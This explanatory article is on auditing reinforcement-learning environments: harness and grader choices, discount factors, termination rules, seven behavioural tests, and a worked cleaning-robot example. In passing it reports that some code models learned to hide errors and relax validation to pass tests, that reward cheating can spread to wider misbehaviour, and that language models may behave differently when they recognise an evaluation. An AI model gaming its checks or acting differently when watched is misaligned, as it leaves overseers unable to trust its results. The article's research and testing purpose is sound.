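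Xiaomi also varies the harness, which is the program that gives a model its instructions and tools and manages what it remembers. It trains with simplified harnesses instead of commercial ones, partly because commercial harnesses contain many instructions that the reward doesn't measure, and a model may ignore these. In tests with three harnesses that the model hadn't trained with, its average success rate rose from about 50% to 66% during training. This is evidence that its coding skill carries over to new harnesses, but it doesn't show whether the model follows the extra instructions in those harnesses.

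### Should graders come first?

Some engineers do check these choices. Park and colleagues describe how a robot engineer trains a policy, watches what it does, changes the environment and trains again. They write that most practitioners adjust the environment and not the algorithm. If the intended behaviour is what the designer would endorse on seeing it, watching the robot is a direct check, and it covers the termination rule, start states and observations together with the reward. Its main weakness is that the engineer sees only the situations in the test. Engineers also don't always record why they changed a setting, so the next person to use the environment may not know the reason for it.

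Developers of large language models can't watch everything in this way. A single training step at Xiaomi involves about 25,000 attempts averaging more than 100,000 tokens each. Developers therefore use programs and other models to search the records, mostly for signs of cheating. A broader search can find more. When Xiaomi had solutions reviewed from a code maintainer's point of view, it found that some models had increasingly learned to hide errors and relax validation to pass more tests. Grading the solutions more closely reduced this behavior.

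There is still a good case for dealing with graders first. A grader that accepts wrong answers directly rewards the wrong behaviour, whatever the time limit. Anthropic's experiments also suggest that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour. Detection can be cheap, since model usage for Rajan's SWE-bench checks cost $14.36. Repairs take more work. SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark, took its maintainers 404 hours to repair or remove 480 of its 731 tasks, and Rajan still found exploitable tests in 23 of 100 tasks from the new version.

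It is less clear how much harm these faults do in training. Rajan cites an experiment in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on problems outside the training set. The experiment measured scores on a benchmark of short programming problems, so it doesn't rule out larger effects on other behaviour. Most grader faults affect a single environment, whereas a discount factor or task mix applies to the whole training run. An unsuitable deadline can influence what a model learns in every environment that uses it, even if all the graders are correct.

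## How can one test what an environment asks for?

A designer can audit these choices in four steps. The first is to write down what each setting is for, and the second is to work out what an ideal agent would do under those settings. Neither step needs training runs, so it makes sense to begin with them. The third is to change one setting at a time, train new agents and compare how they behave. The fourth is to test agents in situations outside their training.

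### What is each setting for?

Any setting, such as a time limit, can be part of the task or only a training aid. By labelling each setting as one or the other, the designer knows what to expect from later tests. Changing a training aid may slow learning but should leave the final behaviour much the same, whereas changing part of the task may rightly alter that behaviour.

Some settings serve both purposes, such as ending an episode when a walker falls. The designer should then note both, along with what the walker should do after a fall.

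The list also needs exact values, which are hard to find in published work. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on self-driving cars, and only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends an "environment contract" that covers the termination and truncation rules and even the units of each observation. Under this contract, if a safety system changes the agent's action before carrying it out, the environment should report both the original and the changed action. Otherwise the agent can't attribute the effect to the right action.

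### What would an ideal agent do?

Before training, the designer can calculate the returns of a few imagined episodes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the ten papers it reviews gave enough detail for this calculation, and in seven of them the crash had the higher return.

Suppose a car earns 1 for every 100 metres and loses 20 for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip, crashing halfway returns 50 − 20 = 30, while staying parked returns 0. Raising the penalty to 60 lowers the crash's return to −10, which correctly ranks it below parking. But a completed trip returns 100, so driving still beats parking on average if more than one trip in 11 succeeds and the rest crash halfway. At the break-even point, the car crashes once every 6 kilometres. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous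 Driving* calculated the break-even crash rate for the nine rewards. Even for the strictest, it was about 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

These calculations left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. An audit of the whole environment should use the actual discount factor, time limit and termination rule.

The same method helps diagnose unwanted behaviour after training. The designer takes a recorded episode, imagines the smallest change that would remove the behaviour, and compares the returns of the original and changed episodes under the training settings. The comparison shows whether the settings favour the unwanted behaviour, favour neither version, or favour the changed version but make it hard to find.

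### Seven tests

The remaining steps require trained agents. Three of the tests below involve training new ones, and the other four work on a finished policy.

| Test | New training? | Result that suggests an unintended instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to every step's reward | Yes | The agent starts to prolong episodes or to cut them short |
| Raise and lower γ | Yes | The agent pursues a different goal or accepts different risks |
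| Hide an observation, or add one | Yes | The agent stops following a cue that it should never have relied on, or starts to separate cases that it used to treat alike |
| Run past the time limit | No | The agent stops, falls or turns reckless around the step at which training episodes ended |
| Widen the start states | No | The agent competently does something other than the task |
| Build levels that separate the likely proxy goals | No | The agent reaches the proxy and neglects the intended goal |
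| Reword the prompt | No | Behaviour changes although the request means the same, or stays the same although the request has changed |

Of these tests, only adding a constant changes the reward. A change in behaviour suggests that the agent is responding to how episodes end, but a constant can also affect learning, as the survival bonus did for simulated walkers. The calculation from the previous step shows whether the best policy has changed. The same caution applies to changes in γ. The designer should also vary γ in the complete training process, because selection among agents can favour long-term influence even when γ is 0.

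If the agent sees a countdown, the designer has to decide what it shows after the time limit. Holding it at a value from the middle of an episode keeps the observation familiar to the agent. Measuring how long the agent keeps going is also better than using a discounted score, which a late fall barely changes.

Besides comparing scores, the designer should look at how episodes end, where the agent spends its time and what it does first. *Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes a standard for keeping full records of agents' runs and the rules used to score them, so that others can later rescore the runs under different rules. The designer should also run training several times for each setting, because agents trained with identical settings can differ by chance.

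When designers revise an environment after each round of tests, they gradually fit it to those tests. Park and colleagues therefore suggest two separate sets of sample environments, one to guide the design and one that nobody uses until the evaluation.

For language models, the prompt test should vary the request itself as well as its wording. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) reports that models rewarded for a particular answer format can keep using it when later asked for another. The study removed the format requirement from the reward, so that only correctness counted, and kept the model, data and training budget the same. On a strict measure that takes format into account, the average gain from training fell from 63 percentage points to 7 for one small model, and from 31 to about −1 for another. The format habit therefore depended on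 the reward and not only on the prompt. The study cautions that rewarding only correct answers doesn't necessarily make a model follow the opposite request.

### An invented example: the cleaning robot

For example, a designer might train a cleaning robot in simulated flats. Each flat has furniture, a charger and one patch of dirt, and the robot starts by the front door. It earns 1 for removing the dirt and loses 0.01 on every step, a penalty meant to make it quick. An episode ends when the robot hits something or after 300 steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. In 98% of the layouts, the dirt is beside the charger. The designer wants a robot that removes dirt wherever it is and never bumps into the furniture.

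The designer labels the collision rule as part of the task and the time limit as a training aid, so the algorithm bootstraps past the limit. The 98% came from the program that generates the flats, and nobody chose it. The effective horizon is 100 steps, and a reward at step 300 has a weight of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05.

The first likely fault concerns collisions. Once the floor is clean, continuing for ever costs 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, and hitting a wall stops the cost. An ideal agent would therefore clean and then crash. It might not even clean. Removing dirt that is d steps away and then crashing returns about

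2γᵈ − 1

while crashing at once returns about 0. So if the dirt is more than about 70 steps away, the agent does better to drive straight into the nearest wall.

A designer who saw the robot ignore distant dirt might blame its short horizon and raise γ to 0.999. This would move the threshold only from 70 steps to about 95. Adding a constant is more informative:

| Constant added to each step | Net reward per step | What an ideal agent does |
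|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | Cleans if the dirt is near enough, then crashes |
| 0.01 | 0 | Cleans at any distance, then has no reason to avoid or seek a crash |
| 0.02 | +0.01 | Cleans at any distance, then avoids crashing |

If the trained robots follow this pattern, the step penalty has made the collision rule encourage crashing. The designer can replace the penalty with the net reward of +0.01, because discounting already favours speed.

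γ matters much more after that repair. Suppose the dirt is 300 steps away, behind a narrow doorway where the robot has a 5% chance of hitting the frame. At γ = 0.99, staying is worth 1 and going through is worth about 0.95 × (1 + 0.05) = 0.9975, so the robot stays. At γ = 0.999, staying is worth 10 and going through is worth about 0.95 × (10 + 0.74) = 10.2, so it goes. A designer who tested γ only before the repair would have concluded that it made little difference.

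The other likely fault is that the robot has learned to go to the charger. Doing so earns the full reward in 98% of the layouts, so the average return is only about 0.02 below the best possible, which is too little to notice on a training curve. It is unclear from earlier experiments whether the remaining 2% of layouts will prevent the fault. A 2% share made this kind of fault far less common in CoinRun but was too small in two of the three maze environments that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested.

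Testing on random layouts wouldn't help much either, because a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none with the dirt and the charger in different rooms. The designer should instead build 100 flats where they are in different rooms. A robot that drives smoothly to the charger and stays there has the wrong goal, while one that gets stuck on the way probably needs more practice. Flats with dirt and no charger would show whether the robot can find dirt at all.

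Finally, the designer should run the robot for 3,000 steps, with new dirt appearing and collisions no longer ending the simulation. Some runs should start in tight spots, such as under a table. Because every collision ended a training episode, the robot has never practised backing away from furniture and may keep pushing against it. The robot receives no written instructions, so the prompt test doesn't apply.

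### Writing the choices down

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a document that a team updates for as long as a system is in use. Its six sections cover basic details, the intent of the optimization, the people and institutions affected, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. Teams using the template record the planning horizon, the observations and actions, and any known reward hacking. They also compare the behaviour that alternative specifications would produce, and log each change with the reason for it.

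The template covers much of what an audit needs, but it mentions curricula only under "engineering tricks" and has no separate entry for start states or termination rules, so a team could fill it in completely without saying why an episode ends.

One worked example covers MovieLens, a website that recommends films. It ranks films mainly by the rating it predicts a user will give, with a small weight on recent popularity, and plans only one step ahead. The report defends this short horizon because MovieLens isn't meant to shift broad patterns in what people watch. Here a setting other than the reward clearly expresses intent. But the report also says the site's data is too coarse to detect such shifts, partly because it records when users enter a rating, not when they saw the film. The section on alternative specifications lists measures such as accuracy and diversity but doesn't compare horizons.

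Gilbert and colleagues also prepared reports on a chatbot, a game-playing program and a traffic-control system, so the form can fit different kinds of systems. The examples don't show whether teams that use it make fewer mistakes. In *Deep RL Course*, an online course from the AI company Hugging Face, Lambert teaches the method and invites the public to write reports on systems that companies don't document. According to the Reward Reports project's own website, many questions remain about how well the framework applies to different uses of reinforcement learning.

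*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) adds that the reports can't track a system's performance on key measures over time. The paper proposes combining them with standard benchmarks and steady user feedback. It also describes a worrying precedent for relying on documents. The United States introduced environmental impact statements in 1970 to examine the effects of large projects, but the statements often ended up justifying those projects.

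*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a newer proposal, is more specific about the reward. It asks researchers to list every component of the reward with its scale and timing, who helped choose it, the horizon, and the results of stress tests that include changes to the reward. It also asks them to state the strongest kind of evidence they have, from analysis of old records up to monitored use.

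### Starting from explicit goals

Another approach is to generate the environment from a statement of the goals. In *Iterative Environment Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Goal-Oriented Specification* (Schwan and Glesner, 2025), the designer describes each goal as a set of states. For a pendulum, the goal is to be within 15 degrees of upright and moving slowly. The designer can also divide a goal into parts, add a measure of the distance to it, or set a safety constraint with a maximum number of violations.

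A program then builds the reward and the termination rule. The agent gets +1 for entering a goal state and −1 for leaving it, so it can't accumulate reward by repeatedly entering and leaving. The episode ends when the agent meets the overall goal or has used up its allowed violations. The program also lets the agent observe how many violations remain, because otherwise the same action could have different consequences in states that look identical.

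Schwan and Glesner tested this on four standard control tasks, with ten training runs for each version. When they specified only the overall goal, 8 runs succeeded for the pendulum and 6 for a two-jointed arm that has to swing itself up. With more detailed specifications and some hand-adjusted weights, agents learned the goals consistently in three of the tasks. In the fourth, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, 6 runs succeeded, compared with 4 in the original environment.

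In one specification, the reward included the horizontal distance to the goal, and the car learned to stand still at the bottom of the hill, probably because it would first have had to back away from the goal to reach it. The goal itself was unchanged, so stating a goal explicitly doesn't guarantee that anything added to help the agent reach it is harmless.

The experiments show that agents can reach goals stated in this way, but not that the goals match what a designer wants. Schwan and Glesner derived these goals from the final states of agents trained in the original environments. The specification also leaves out the discount factor, which they list with the learning algorithm's settings as 0.999 for a lunar lander and 0.99 for the other tasks.

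### Letting a program choose the settings

In *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design*, Wolgast and Nieße searched over environment designs much as engineers search for a good learning rate. Their program proposed a design, trained agents in it, measured their performance and used the results to propose another. It controlled 15 design choices, including the reward weights, the mix of real and random training data, and which observations the agent received.

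The tasks were five problems in running a power grid, where an agent has to keep the grid within its limits, usually at the lowest cost. The program measured these two aims separately, so the designer could see the trade-off and choose a balance. In all five problems, the best designs it found matched or beat a design researchers had made by hand. In one problem, which involves cutting customers' power to protect the grid, the manual design did not reliably keep the grid within its limits. The best automatic design did so 7% more often than a conventional solver. It seems to have succeeded mainly because it used more random training data.

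Only two to five of the 15 choices had a statistically significant effect, so an auditor may be able to focus on a few of them. But the significant choices varied between problems, and some of the others might have proved significant with more data.

The results also depended on the learning algorithm. When Wolgast and Nieße optimized an environment for one algorithm and then used another in it, the agent for one problem stayed within the limits almost perfectly but had the worst costs of the four combinations they compared. A designer who changes the algorithm should therefore repeat the behavioural tests, even if the environment is the same.

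A search of this kind optimizes only what the designer measures. If neither measure detects some harm, the search may select a setting that causes it. The evaluation therefore has to capture the designer's intent, and it needs the same scrutiny as a reward.

### What can the tests miss?

Changing one setting at a time can miss interactions, as the cleaning robot shows. With seven settings and two values for each, one-at-a-time testing requires eight versions of the environment, but testing every combination requires 128. A practical compromise is to test the pairs that a calculation shows to be linked, such as the termination rule and the sign of the rewards, or γ and the length of a time step.

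Retraining is also expensive. The automated search used 300 training runs for each power-grid problem, and a single round of reinforcement learning for a large language model can cost millions of dollars. Shorter runs can help. Wolgast and Nieße searched with runs of 40,000 steps, then tested designs for two of the problems over 500,000 steps. With the original algorithm, those designs still outperformed the manual one. It is less certain that small language models predict the results of large ones equally well, so developers of the largest models will have to rely more on calculations and on tests of the finished policy.

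Nobody can list every proxy goal. A search for levels with high regret can reveal some that the designer didn't think of, provided the level generator can produce levels that expose them. Random tests can limit the plausible failure rate, but only for layouts that the generator can produce. If a robot passes 300 randomly drawn layouts, the designer can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of layouts drawn in the same way.

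Language models are harder to test because they may recognize a test and behave differently in it. Developers can build tests from records of real use, remove obvious signs of an evaluation, and check whether behaviour changes when the prompt says nobody is watching. A change would be strong evidence of a problem. But if nothing changes, the model may still have recognized the test from some other sign or not believed the prompt.
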